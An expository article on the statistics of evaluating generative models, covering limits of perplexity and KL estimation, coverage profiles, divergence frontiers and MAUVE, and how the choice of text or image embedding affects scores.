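Step 1 requires knowing which model gives each item the higher probability. An evaluator with only samples from Q₁ and Q₂ would have to approximate A, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart. The guarantee would then no longer hold automatically.

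### What perplexity can rank

Perplexity ranks models by estimated KL(P‖Q), so it inherits the problem of rare events. Aiyer and colleagues show that it also fails to rank models by total variation, within any constant factor. An example of their type has three outcomes:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (garbage) | Total variation from P | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – | – |
| Q₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
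| Q₂ | almost 1 | 0.1 × e⁻²⁰ | 0 | 0.1 | 2.23 |

Half of Q₁'s output is garbage, while Q₂ merely leaves out one tenth of the data. Perplexity ranks Q₁ higher because, like KL(P‖Q), it hardly penalises garbage, and a larger sample only makes that ranking more certain. Total variation penalises garbage and omissions equally.

Perplexity ranks models by total variation distance from the data, to within ε, if at least one candidate's density is within a fraction Δ of the data density at every point, where Δ is at most of order ε². For ε = 0.1, that candidate must be within about 1 per cent of the data density everywhere, up to a constant factor. The evaluator cannot check this from a sample.

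### Truncated measures

Rare events cause the trouble with KL divergence, so an obvious remedy is to limit their influence. Chen and colleagues use the coverage profile, which is the probability that a real item is at least N times more likely under the data than under the model. An item that the model makes a billion times too rare counts no more than one it makes N times too rare. The coverage profile matters when a user draws N responses from a model and keeps the best one, because this works only if the model produces a good response at least occasionally.

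The coverage profile is bounded, but Aiyer and colleagues prove that it is not weakly evaluable either. Let N = 2, and let P give two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Model Q₁ gives them 0.45 and 0.55, and Q₂ gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Q₁ gives the common outcome exactly half its probability under P, so its coverage profile is 0.9. Q₂ does the same only to the rare outcome, so its profile is 0.1, which is better. If an amount of probability too small to detect moves from the common outcome to the rare one in P, the ratio of P to Q₁ on the common outcome drops just below 2. The profile of Q₁ then falls to 0 while that of Q₂ stays at about 0.1, which reverses the ranking.

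The proof relies on the sharp threshold at N. The measure becomes strongly evaluable if every ratio stays at least a fixed distance from N and every real outcome has some minimum probability. With N = 2, a distance of 0.5, a minimum probability of 0.01, and ε and δ both 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 67,000 real items. But a minimum probability of 0.01 allows at most 100 different outcomes, which rules out ordinary text.

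Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the threshold change. In their tournament, each model's score is the largest fraction of real items to which any one rival assigns at least N times the probability that the model does, and the lowest score wins. With N = 10,000, one version of their guarantee is that the winner's coverage at a threshold of 1,000,000 is, up to a constant factor, no worse than the best candidate's coverage at a threshold of 100 plus 0.01 and a term that shrinks as 1/n. The guarantee is loose, but it needs no lower limit on probabilities. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the tournament chose training checkpoints that solved more problems in N attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

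Aiyer and colleagues also consider a KL divergence that ignores the worst-fitting data, up to a share β. Perplexity cannot rank models by this divergence within any constant factor, and no procedure can rank them by it with a factor of 1. The proof relies on a hidden random half of a huge set of outcomes, as in the total variation example. It is still unknown whether a procedure other than perplexity could rank models by this divergence within a larger factor.

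### The logarithmic limit on lower bounds

Sample size limits even a guaranteed lower bound, such as "the divergence is at least 30 nats". *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves this for someone who knows P completely and uses that knowledge and N ≥ 2 samples from Q to compute a number B. If B is a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, Q and δ, then B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, whatever Q is.

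The argument compares Q with the mixture Q′ = (1 − 1/N)Q + (1/N)P. Q′ gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln N, and a valid bound B must usually stay below ln N on samples from Q′. But there is at least a 1 in 4 chance that all N draws from Q′ come from its Q component, in which case they have the same distribution as N draws from Q. If B often exceeded ln N on samples from Q, it would therefore exceed ln N too often on samples from Q′ to be valid.

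The limit is 9.2 nats with 10,000 samples and 13.8 with a million. Guaranteeing a bound of 50 nats would take at least e⁵⁰ samples, or about 5 × 10²¹. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for an evaluator who knows neither distribution and has n samples from each.

When the evaluator knows the model Q and has only samples from P, the theorem with P and Q swapped limits lower bounds on KL(Q‖P), but not on KL(P‖Q). For example, suppose Q is a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1, and about half of 10,000 real items are below 0. Q gives that region a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Grouping outcomes never increases KL divergence, so the evaluator can compare P and Q on just the two regions above and below 0, which gives a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) of about 25 nats.

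The limit also disappears if the evaluator makes strong assumptions. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 10 apart, an evaluator who assumed the normal shape and the variance could use 10,000 samples from each to estimate the KL divergence of 50 nats with a standard error of about 0.14. The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for all distributions. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information, a KL divergence that measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, with an estimator that lacks such a guarantee. It performed better than lower-bound methods in their synthetic experiments.

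### Worst-case error with k outcomes

*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) shows that when there are only k possible outcomes, every estimator of the divergence has infinite worst-case mean squared error, however large the samples. This holds for any k ≥ 2, even if Q gives some probability to everything P can produce.

In one example, two outcomes each have a probability of 0.5 under P. The first outcome has a probability of e^(−s) under one possible model and 1/(2s) under another. With s = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is about 500,000 nats for the first model and 6.6 nats for the second. In 10,000 draws from either model, the first outcome will almost certainly not appear. Raising s makes the possible error in a KL estimate arbitrarily large.

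The error becomes finite if the density ratio p/q never exceeds some bound f. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, independently reached the same conclusions and extended them to the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of (√p − √q)², and the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of p²/q, minus 1. For the worst-case error to approach zero, the number of real items n and the number of generated items m must greatly exceed the scales given in the table. The figures in brackets are for k = 10,000 and f = 100.

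| Measure | Bound on p/q | Real items n | Generated items m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | not needed | k/ln k (1,100) | k/ln k (1,100) |
| KL(P‖Q) | f | k/ln k (1,100) | kf/ln k (109,000) |
| Chi-squared | f | f² (10,000) | the larger of kf²/ln k and f³ (10.9 million) |

The number of generated items needed to estimate KL depends on f because an outcome can be f times rarer in the model's output than in the data. This is convenient because an evaluator can usually generate more items but may not be able to collect more real ones. These requirements are for the best possible estimators. An estimator that plugs in observed frequencies, with a correction for zero counts, needs about ln k times as many items.

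Rare outcomes also make it harder to learn a distribution accurately in KL divergence. In *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, van der Hoeven and Olkhovskaia (2025) find that the extra difficulty compared with total variation disappears if every outcome has a probability of at least order ln(k/δ)/n.

### Assumptions that make estimation possible

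Every useful estimate of KL divergence therefore depends on assumptions about P and Q. Five are common, and a sample can test them only in part:

| Assumption | How it helps | What a sample can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded density ratio | Limits what an unseen outcome can add | That a proposed bound is too low, but not that it holds |
| Smooth densities | Nearby items give information about the density at a point | Large irregularities, but not narrow dips or spikes |
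| Overlapping supports | Rules out one cause of an infinite divergence | Overlap where items are common |
| Low dimension | Leaves fewer regions to cover with samples | An approximate dimension at the scale of the sample |
| Well-specified function class | Makes the true density or ratio one of the functions the estimator can fit | A poor fit on held-out items, but not errors in unsampled regions |

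Suppose that 5 per cent of real items fall in some region and none of 10,000 generated items do. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, the model's probability for the region is below about 0.0003, so the density ratio must exceed 100 somewhere in it, which refutes a proposed bound of 100. But N generated items cannot confirm a bound of N, for the reason McAllester and Stratos use in their proof. The mixture Q′ satisfies the bound and Q may violate it by any amount, yet samples from the two can look the same.

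Estimation from continuous data is feasible only when the densities are smooth, because two samples almost never contain the same point. Bu and colleagues point out that methods for continuous data rely on this smoothness, and that sharp dips in a density can still make KL divergence hard to estimate. According to *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020), even the best possible method converges more slowly when the densities can approach zero than when they stay above a fixed positive level.

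The effect of dimension is easiest to see with tests that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, which define the Wasserstein-1 distance. On a grid with spacing 0.1, such tests can produce every pattern of high and low values with a margin of 0.1. The grid has about 100 points in a unit square and about 10²⁰ in a 20-dimensional unit cube. An evaluator can estimate the dimension of real data by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, although the estimate may change at distances too short for the sample to cover.

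Even if a classifier separates the two samples perfectly, the underlying distributions may still overlap. When the samples mix, the evaluator can confirm overlap for most of the data, but a region with a probability below about 3/n can easily contain none of the n real items.

A bound on the ratio is the only assumption that an evaluator can enforce. Comparing P with the mixture R_λ, as the divergence frontier does, keeps the ratio at or below 1/λ for any P and Q.

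## The divergence frontier and its single-number summaries

Suppose one model reproduces the data perfectly half the time and outputs garbage the other half, while another never outputs garbage but leaves out half of the data. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the data and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.216, because neither measure changes when the data distribution P and the model distribution Q swap places. The KL divergences distinguish the models, but only because a different direction is infinite for each.

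In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues found the same problem in trained GANs. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a popular score that fits a normal distribution to the features a neural network extracts from each set of images and measures the distance between the two fits. Two GANs trained on handwritten digits both had an FID of 49, but one produced good images of a few digits and the other produced poor images of all ten. In a controlled test where the "real data" were photographs of five kinds of object, a collection that lacked one kind and a collection that included a sixth also had similar FIDs.

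### Precision and recall through a shared component

Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single score with two quantities. Loosely, precision is the share of the model's output that is realistic, and recall is the share of the data that the model covers. The exact definition looks for a distribution μ that is a component of both P and Q:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P,

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

Here ν_P is the part of the data that the model misses, and ν_Q is the part of the model's output that does not match the data. If such distributions exist, Q has precision α at recall β.

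Different choices of μ give different pairs, as the four-outcome example shows. The model produces outcome 3 half as often as it should, which could count as too little of outcome 3 or as too much of outcomes 1 and 2. If μ is P, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.5, because including P in Q with weight 0.5 already uses up all of the model's outcome 3. If μ is instead the model's output without outcome 4, precision and recall are both 0.9.

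A curve records the best available pairs. For every positive number t, it has a point with

α(t) = the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of t·p(x) and q(x),

β(t) = α(t)/t.

At t = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation. In the example, t = 0.5 gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, t = 0.75 gives 0.7 and 0.93, and t = 1 gives 0.9 for both. The largest precision on the curve is 0.9 and the largest recall is 1, but no single point reaches both.

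The largest precision is the probability that Q gives to the support of P, and the largest recall is the probability that P gives to the support of Q. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) argues that these two extremes are enough, and estimates them with nearest neighbours. In *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) say that most later scores do the same. They object that both extremes are 1 for any two normal distributions with the same variance, however far apart the means are. If the means are 10 apart and the variance is 1, precision and recall are both only 6 × 10⁻⁷ at t = 1, so the rest of the curve shows a difference that the extremes miss.

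*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives a more vivid example. The "data" are images of pure random noise, and the model produces one photograph of a dog with a little noise added. The largest precision is 1, because random noise could in principle produce any image, including that dog.

### Frontiers of Rényi divergences

Djolonga and colleagues generalise the shared component. They introduce a third distribution R and measure how far it is from P and from Q with a Rényi divergence. R belongs to the frontier if no other distribution lowers both divergences at once. A Rényi divergence heavily penalises its first distribution for putting probability where its second has little, so the order matters and there are two kinds of frontier:

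- The exclusive frontier uses the divergences of R from Q and of R from P. R has to stay where both P and Q have probability, so it approximates their overlap.
- The inclusive frontier uses the divergences of P from R and of Q from R. R has to cover everything that either P or Q produces, so it approximates their union.

As the order of the Rényi divergence goes to infinity, the exclusive frontier becomes the precision-recall curve. In this limit, the divergence of R from P is the logarithm of the largest ratio of R's density to P's. If that ratio is 2, R can have a weight of at most 1/2 as a component of P. When R is the component that P and Q share, this maximum weight is the recall, and the same calculation with Q in place of P gives the precision. At order 0, the divergence of P from Q is −ln Q(support of P), which depends only on the largest precision.

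Djolonga and colleagues proved the link to precision-recall curves for distributions with finitely many outcomes. Siry, Webster and colleagues extended the proof to all distributions in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020). They also showed that the precision-recall curve contains the same information as the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's hits against its false alarms, and the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. This fits *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019), which expresses precision and recall as weighted sums of the two error rates of the best possible classifier.

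KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1, and "divergence frontier" usually means its inclusive frontier. The exclusive KL frontier would be much harder to estimate. For the normal distributions with means 10 apart, the balanced R on the exclusive frontier is a normal distribution halfway between them, and both of its coordinates are 12.5 nats. If P and Q do not overlap, no R has two finite exclusive coordinates. By contrast, the coordinates of the balanced point on the inclusive frontier never exceed 0.69 nats.

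### Why mixtures trace the KL frontier

The search for R seems to range over every possible distribution, but the answer is always a mixture R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Pillutla and colleagues prove this by minimising a weighted sum of the two coordinates. For any R,

λKL(P‖R) + (1 − λ)KL(Q‖R) = λKL(P‖R_λ) + (1 − λ)KL(Q‖R_λ) + KL(R_λ‖R).

This holds because replacing R by R_λ on the left-hand side changes each logarithm by ln(R_λ/R), whether the average is over P or over Q. Averaging this term over P with weight λ and over Q with weight 1 − λ is the same as averaging it over R_λ, which gives KL(R_λ‖R) by definition.

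Only the last term of the identity depends on R, and it is zero when R = R_λ and positive otherwise, so R_λ minimises the weighted sum. A distribution with both coordinates lower than those of R_λ would have a lower weighted sum, so none exists and R_λ is on the frontier. Both coordinates are convex functions of R, so minimising weighted sums finds the whole frontier, and every frontier point between the two ends is R_λ for some λ.

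The identity holds in the four-outcome example. With λ = 1/2 and R = Q, the left-hand side is half of KL(P‖Q), or 0.0693 nats. On the right-hand side, the first two terms add up to 0.0432 and KL(R_λ‖Q) is 0.0262, which gives the same total apart from rounding.

### The bound on each coordinate

R_λ contains P with weight λ, so its density is at least λp(x) at every point. The ratio of p to the density of R_λ is therefore at most 1/λ, and

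KL(P‖R_λ) ≤ ln(1/λ).

By the same argument, KL(Q‖R_λ) ≤ ln(1/(1 − λ)). At λ = 1/2, both limits are ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

This removes the difficulty with rare events. In the three-point construction, an outcome with a probability of one in a million accounted for a KL divergence of 10 nats. At λ = 1/2, it adds at most 0.000001 × ln 2 to KL(P‖R_λ), so never seeing it adds almost no error to an evaluator's estimate.

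The bound does not help when there are too many outcomes to sample. In the earlier example with 10¹² equally likely items, KL(P‖R_λ) at λ = 1/2 is 0 if P equals Q and ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, if P covers only a random half of the items. A sample of 10,000 items is still too small to distinguish the two cases. Frontier points can be estimated when there are few enough outcomes, so evaluators often group outcomes to reduce their number.

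The bound also weakens towards the ends of the curve. As λ approaches 0, R_λ approaches Q, and KL(P‖R_λ) approaches KL(P‖Q), whose estimation error is infinite in the worst case even with only two outcomes. As λ approaches 1, KL(Q‖R_λ) approaches KL(Q‖P), which is just as hard to estimate. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021) therefore cut off both ends in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*. For a fixed number of outcomes, they prove that the largest error over all λ between λ₀ and 1 − λ₀ shrinks to zero as the samples grow, without assuming anything about the density ratio. Their bound on the error is proportional to 1/λ₀, so including more of the ends requires larger samples.

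The table gives points on the frontier of the four-outcome example, with the upper limits in brackets.

| λ | KL(P‖R_λ) | KL(Q‖R_λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.120 (2.303) | 0.001 (0.105) |
| 0.5 | 0.0575 (0.693) | 0.0288 (0.693) |
| 0.9 | 0.010 (0.105) | 0.166 (2.303) |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 (0.001) | 0.622 (6.908) |

KL(P‖R_λ) is at most KL(P‖Q) = 0.139, but KL(Q‖R_λ) has no upper limit because real data never include outcome 4. As λ approaches 1, KL(Q‖R_λ) grows by about 0.23 nats each time 1 − λ falls by a factor of ten.

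### Reading the coordinates

Researchers disagree about which coordinate measures unrealistic output and which measures omissions. Pillutla and colleagues associate KL(Q‖R) with unrealistic output. Djolonga and colleagues, discussing the inclusive frontier, instead associate the distance between P and R with lost precision, which means more unrealistic output.

Each reading fits part of the curve. For the model that outputs garbage half the time, the equal mixture of P and Q is one quarter garbage, so KL(P‖R_λ) is −ln 0.75, or 0.288 nats, and KL(Q‖R_λ) is 0.144. For the model that omits half the data, the two values are swapped. So at the midpoint, garbage mainly raises KL(P‖R_λ), as Djolonga and colleagues suggest. Towards the ends, the pattern reverses. The garbage model's KL(P‖R_λ) stays below 0.693, while its KL(Q‖R_λ) passes 3 nats at λ = 0.999 and keeps growing as λ approaches 1.

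An evaluator therefore needs the whole curve, or at least points far from its middle, to tell these faults apart. Those points are also the hardest to estimate.

### Three summaries

Papers that compare many models usually reduce the curve to one number. Pillutla and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The MAUVE score is the area under a transformed version of the frontier. Each point (x, y) on the frontier becomes (e^(−cx), e^(−cy)), where c is a positive constant chosen by the evaluator. This fits the curve inside the unit square, even if the frontier is unbounded. The evaluator then adds the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) and computes the area under the curve. The score is 1 if P and Q are identical, and if they differ, it approaches 0 as c grows.

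The frontier integral, introduced by Liu and colleagues, is an average over λ:

FI(P, Q) = 2 × the integral from 0 to 1 of [λKL(P‖R_λ) + (1 − λ)KL(Q‖R_λ)] dλ.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The weights keep it finite, because each coordinate has little weight at the end where it can become large. It is also an f-divergence, so an evaluator who knows the density ratio does not need to compute the frontier at all. The frontier integral is the average over Q of f(r), where

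f(r) = (r + 1)/2 − r ln r/(r − 1),

with f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1/2. In the four-outcome example, only outcomes 3 and 4 contribute. Outcome 3 has r = 2 and f(2) = 0.114, and outcome 4 has r = 0. The model gives each a probability of 0.1, so the frontier integral is 0.1 × 0.114 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.061.

The midpoint summary is the average of the two coordinates at λ = 1/2. This average equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.0432 nats in the example.

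| Summary | Four-outcome model | Model with half garbage |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE, c = 1 | 0.994 | 0.893 |
| MAUVE, c = 5 | 0.893 | 0.277 |
| MAUVE, c = 10 | 0.708 | 0.044 |
| Frontier integral | 0.061 | 0.307 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.043 | 0.216 |

The garbage model's frontier integral and Jensen-Shannon divergence are exactly five times those of the four-outcome model. This is because half of the garbage model's output has r = 2 and the other half has r = 0, while in the four-outcome model only a tenth of the output has r = 2, another tenth has r = 0, and the rest matches the data.

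### What a MAUVE value means

A MAUVE score of 0.893 could come from a model that produces bad output a tenth of the time if c is 5, or half the time if c is 1. A published score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing c.

Pillutla and colleagues write that c changes the value of the score but not the order in which it ranks models. This is true if one model's frontier lies below the other's everywhere, but it can be false if the frontiers cross. Suppose that 82.5 per cent of real items are of one kind and 17.5 per cent of another, and that a model swaps these proportions. With c = 1, this model scores 0.899 and the half-garbage model scores 0.893. With c = 10, their scores are 0.038 and 0.044, so the order reverses. A large c makes the score depend mostly on the middle of the frontier, where the half-garbage model does better.

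The score also depends on how the evaluator represents and groups the items. If outcomes 3 and 4 fell into one group, P and Q would both give that group a probability of 0.2, and the score would be a perfect 1 for any c. Two MAUVE values are comparable only if the evaluator used the same c, representation, grouping and sample size for both.

All three summaries stay the same when P and Q are swapped, so they give the half-garbage model and the model that omits half the data the same score. Sajjadi and colleagues used a curve to avoid this ambiguity. The choice among the three probably matters little in practice, since Pillutla and colleagues found that the summaries based on f-divergences all ranked their text generators in the same order.

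### Summaries that keep two numbers

Sajjadi and colleagues summarise a precision-recall curve with two scores instead of the usual F₁, because F₁ also treats precision and recall alike. F₈ is the highest value that a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall reaches on the curve when the weighting strongly favours recall. F₁/₈ is the equivalent when the weighting strongly favours precision. The four-outcome model has an F₈ of 0.985 and an F₁/₈ of 0.9, and the lower F₁/₈ correctly suggests that its main fault is unrealistic output. Sajjadi and colleagues used the two scores to compare seven types of GAN with variational autoencoders on images of clothing, each with 100 different training settings. The autoencoders generally had lower precision, higher recall or both, as many researchers had believed without a measurement to support it.

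Sykes and colleagues point out that each F-score depends on only one point of the curve. F-scores mostly miss cases where the model produces the right kinds of item in the wrong proportions. They suggest two alternatives. One is the point where a line from the origin divides the area under the curve in half, which responds to wrong proportions as well as to omissions and garbage. The other is a pair of values, the precision at a small fixed recall, such as 0.05, and the recall when precision is fixed at that same value.

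Even two numbers, such as precision and recall, can fail to show what is wrong with a model. Sykes and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image model, to generate sets of 40,000 landscapes from a single prompt at different guidance scales, and compared each set with a reference set made at a scale of 5. A higher guidance scale makes images follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Measures of precision and recall both fell whether the scale was raised or lowered, although the faults were different. Low guidance produced more varied, poorer images, while high guidance seemed to exaggerate the prompt, for example with more vivid colours.

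## Choosing the representation in which samples are compared

Real and generated samples of long texts or photographs almost never share an item, even for a perfect model, so counting exact matches is useless. Evaluators instead use an embedding to turn each item into a vector (a list of numbers) and compare the two sets of vectors. A useful embedding gives similar items nearby vectors, so an item's neighbours provide evidence about the density ratio at that point.

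Most embeddings come from neural networks built for another purpose. For text, MAUVE normally uses the internal state of GPT-2 large after the last token. For images, FID uses 2,048 numbers from Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

### The data-processing inequality

An embedding φ turns P and Q into two distributions over vectors, P_φ and Q_φ. According to the data-processing inequality, this can never raise an f-divergence:

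D_f(P_φ‖Q_φ) ≤ D_f(P‖Q).

The proof uses only the convexity of f. If several items share a vector, the density ratio at that vector is the average of r over the model's outputs that have it. By convexity, f of this average is at most the average of f(r) over the same outputs. Averaging over all vectors gives the inequality. The two sides are equal if r is the same for all items that share a vector, because the embedding then discards only details that do not help distinguish real items from generated ones.

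The four-outcome example shows the possible results:

| Outcomes that share a vector | KL(P_φ‖Q_φ) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.139 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.139 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.108 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 |

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the exact loss in KL divergence from grouping items. The loss is the KL divergence between real and generated items within each group, averaged over the groups weighted by their probabilities under P. When outcomes 1 and 3 share a vector, the loss is 0.031 nats.

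The embedding turns the mixture R_λ into the same mixture of P_φ and Q_φ, so it cannot increase either frontier coordinate or lower the true MAUVE score. A high score may mean that the model is good or that the embedding removes differences between its samples and real data. A large true divergence between the embedded distributions is less ambiguous, because the divergence between P and Q must be at least as large.

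The inequality does not apply to estimates. In small samples, chance differences can make an estimated divergence too high, and unseen rare items can make it too low. An embedding that discards information can therefore produce a higher estimate than one that keeps it.

Even an embedding that keeps all the information can hide a fault from the estimator. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the last-token state of a model like GPT-2 almost surely differs for every text. In principle, this embedding leaves every f-divergence unchanged. But an estimator with a finite sample has to treat nearby vectors as alike, for instance by sorting them into cells, which loses information. If a fault moves the vectors only slightly, the estimate barely changes.

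Unlike an f-divergence, the Fréchet distance used in FID changes when the embedding is rescaled. Doubling every vector quadruples it, even though the vectors carry the same information, so its values are comparable only within one embedding.

### Experiments on GPT-2 text

Much of the evidence on text embeddings comes from GPT-2, whose output is much easier to tell from human writing than that of current models. Pillutla and colleagues computed MAUVE with several embeddings for GPT-2 models of different sizes and with different decoding rules. For each embedding, the table gives the rank correlation of the resulting scores with the default scores and, where available, with human ratings of how human-like the texts were. The correlations include the usual worst-case allowance for random variation.

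| Embedding | Correlation with default MAUVE | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (default) | 1 | 0.857 |
| RoBERTa | 0.962 | – |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.993 | 0.928 |
| N-gram kernel | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Subsequence kernel | 0.783 | 0.286 |

RoBERTa is a network trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. With RoBERTa's representation, as with GPT-2's, nucleus sampling scored better than unaltered sampling, and both scored better than always choosing the most likely token. The RoBERTa scores did not reproduce one oddity in the human ratings, where the small GPT-2 model scored better than the medium one under unaltered sampling.

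GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. Pillutla and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in a text, so shuffling the words leaves the result unchanged. A model that used the right words in a random order would therefore get an excellent score. The score still agreed with human judgments slightly better than the default did, which suggests that the GPT-2 systems differed enough in word choice to be ranked without considering word order.

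The two kernels measure similarity from strings of tokens. The N-gram kernel divides the number of three-token sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either, and the subsequence kernel also counts matches with gaps. The representation may not fully explain their poor results. To limit computing time, Pillutla and colleagues used only 800 texts for one kernel and 200 for the other, compared with 5,000 for the default, and estimated the score from nearest neighbours instead of clusters.

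Another experiment tested whether an embedding favours the model it comes from. Embeddings from GPT-2 and from Grover, a model built to write news, both put Grover's articles closer to real news, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.971.

### Clustering or embedding?

By default, MAUVE embeds the texts, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how often real and generated texts fall in each cluster. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the score agrees with human judgments because of the clusters, not the divergence frontier. They compared eight GPT-2 systems using five divergences, estimating each divergence both from clusters of GPT-2 embeddings and from 5-gram models fitted to the real and generated texts. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four.

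Every divergence agreed better with human ratings when it was computed from clusters. Two older measures, KL(Q‖P) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, did slightly better than the area under the frontier. But the cluster-based probabilities of generated texts correlated negatively with the model's actual probabilities, while the 5-gram probabilities correlated strongly and positively. Clusters therefore seem to estimate the divergence between the original text distributions poorly, even though they predict human ratings better.

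Pillutla and colleagues reply that the embedding matters more than the clustering. They kept the embedding but replaced the clusters with nearest neighbours, a classifier or fitted normal distributions. With the best settings, each method's correlation with human ratings was at least 0.857, as high as with clusters.

This reply is convincing on whether clustering is necessary, because the later experiments removed only the clusters. The 5-gram comparison had removed the embedding as well, so it could not show which of the two helped. The evidence that a learned embedding is necessary is weaker, because it relies partly on the kernel results, which used small samples. The two groups agree that the choice of divergence makes little difference.

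### Errors in known places

Two embeddings whose rankings are highly correlated may still detect different faults. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) split 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each into two halves and compared them. They then replaced ten consecutive tokens in every paragraph of one half with random tokens.

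| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

A careful reader could pick out nearly every altered paragraph, so the two distributions hardly overlap and the true score is close to zero. With GPT-2, the score fell by only 1.3 per cent when the nonsense was at the start of the text. He et al. found that GPT-2's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token influences the current state, were concentrated on recent tokens. The final state therefore depends mostly on the end of the text.

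RoBERTa has weaknesses too. Swapping sentences within a paragraph did not reliably lower its score or GPT-2's. ELECTRA, a network trained to spot replaced words, passed this test, but it penalised missing articles and prepositions much more heavily than other measures did.

Pimentel and colleagues found that, when texts were compared using clusters of GPT-2 embeddings, removing every "a", "an" and "the" from human texts barely changed the score, while shuffling the words changed it a lot. The human texts without articles still scored better than GPT-2 xl's output. The researchers suggest that insensitivity to small surface errors may help rank models that already write grammatically, but that developers could also exploit it to raise their scores.

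### Newer text embeddings

Kornhardt and colleagues generated new texts with the same eight GPT-2 settings and reused the earlier human ratings. When they replaced GPT-2 as the embedding model with either OLMo2, a more recent language model, or Dream, which uses context on both sides of each token, MAUVE's correlation with the ratings of human-likeness rose from 0.857 to 0.881. That is the smallest possible increase in a rank correlation for eight systems with no ties. The newer embeddings may well be better, but eight systems are too few to show it.

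The paper's own distance, SOL, gave a larger improvement by keeping the vectors for all of a text's tokens, instead of only the last one, and comparing the resulting collections. With Dream, its correlation with the human-like ratings was 0.952. Averaging the token vectors is simpler but loses their spread. MAUVE with averaged vectors was already near zero when a meaningless marker made up 10 per cent of the text, so it could not distinguish moderate damage from severe damage.

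Sentence encoders, which are usually trained for search, place texts with similar meanings close together and discard some of the wording. Many also have a short input limit, and text beyond it has no effect on the score. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five encoders from earlier MAUVE evaluations with limits between 75 and 256 tokens. The study instead used encoders specialised in scientific and medical text, whose 512-token limit matched the length of its generated texts.

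There is still no standard replacement for GPT-2. *ELF* (2026), for example, reports MAUVE scores computed from the first 512 tokens with the ModernBERT-large encoder. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, warns that MAUVE depends strongly on the quality of the embedding.

### Image encoders

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested the usual image embedding against human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models and collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants, who judged whether an image was real or generated. The researchers considered a model more realistic the more often participants were wrong.

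Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four image collections and tied with GANs on the fourth, which contained faces. Yet FID often ranked GANs higher. With Inception features, none of the common measures correlated strongly with human judgement except on CIFAR-10, the simplest collection. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels, largely removed the disagreement with human judgement.

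Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the Fréchet distance suggest why. With Inception, these regions were typically outside the face in photographs of faces, and they covered a single object in images of bedrooms. With DINOv2, they usually covered the whole scene as well as its main objects. With CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, they were concentrated on the main objects.

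FID also rewards variety, which people judging one image at a time cannot see. Stein and colleagues therefore checked whether the diffusion models were simply less varied, and found that they were not. One GAN had a better FID than most diffusion models even though the variety within its image categories was further from that of real data. The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 is itself biased toward realism over variety. As with text, the encoder mattered more than the distance, since the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked models almost identically within each embedding.

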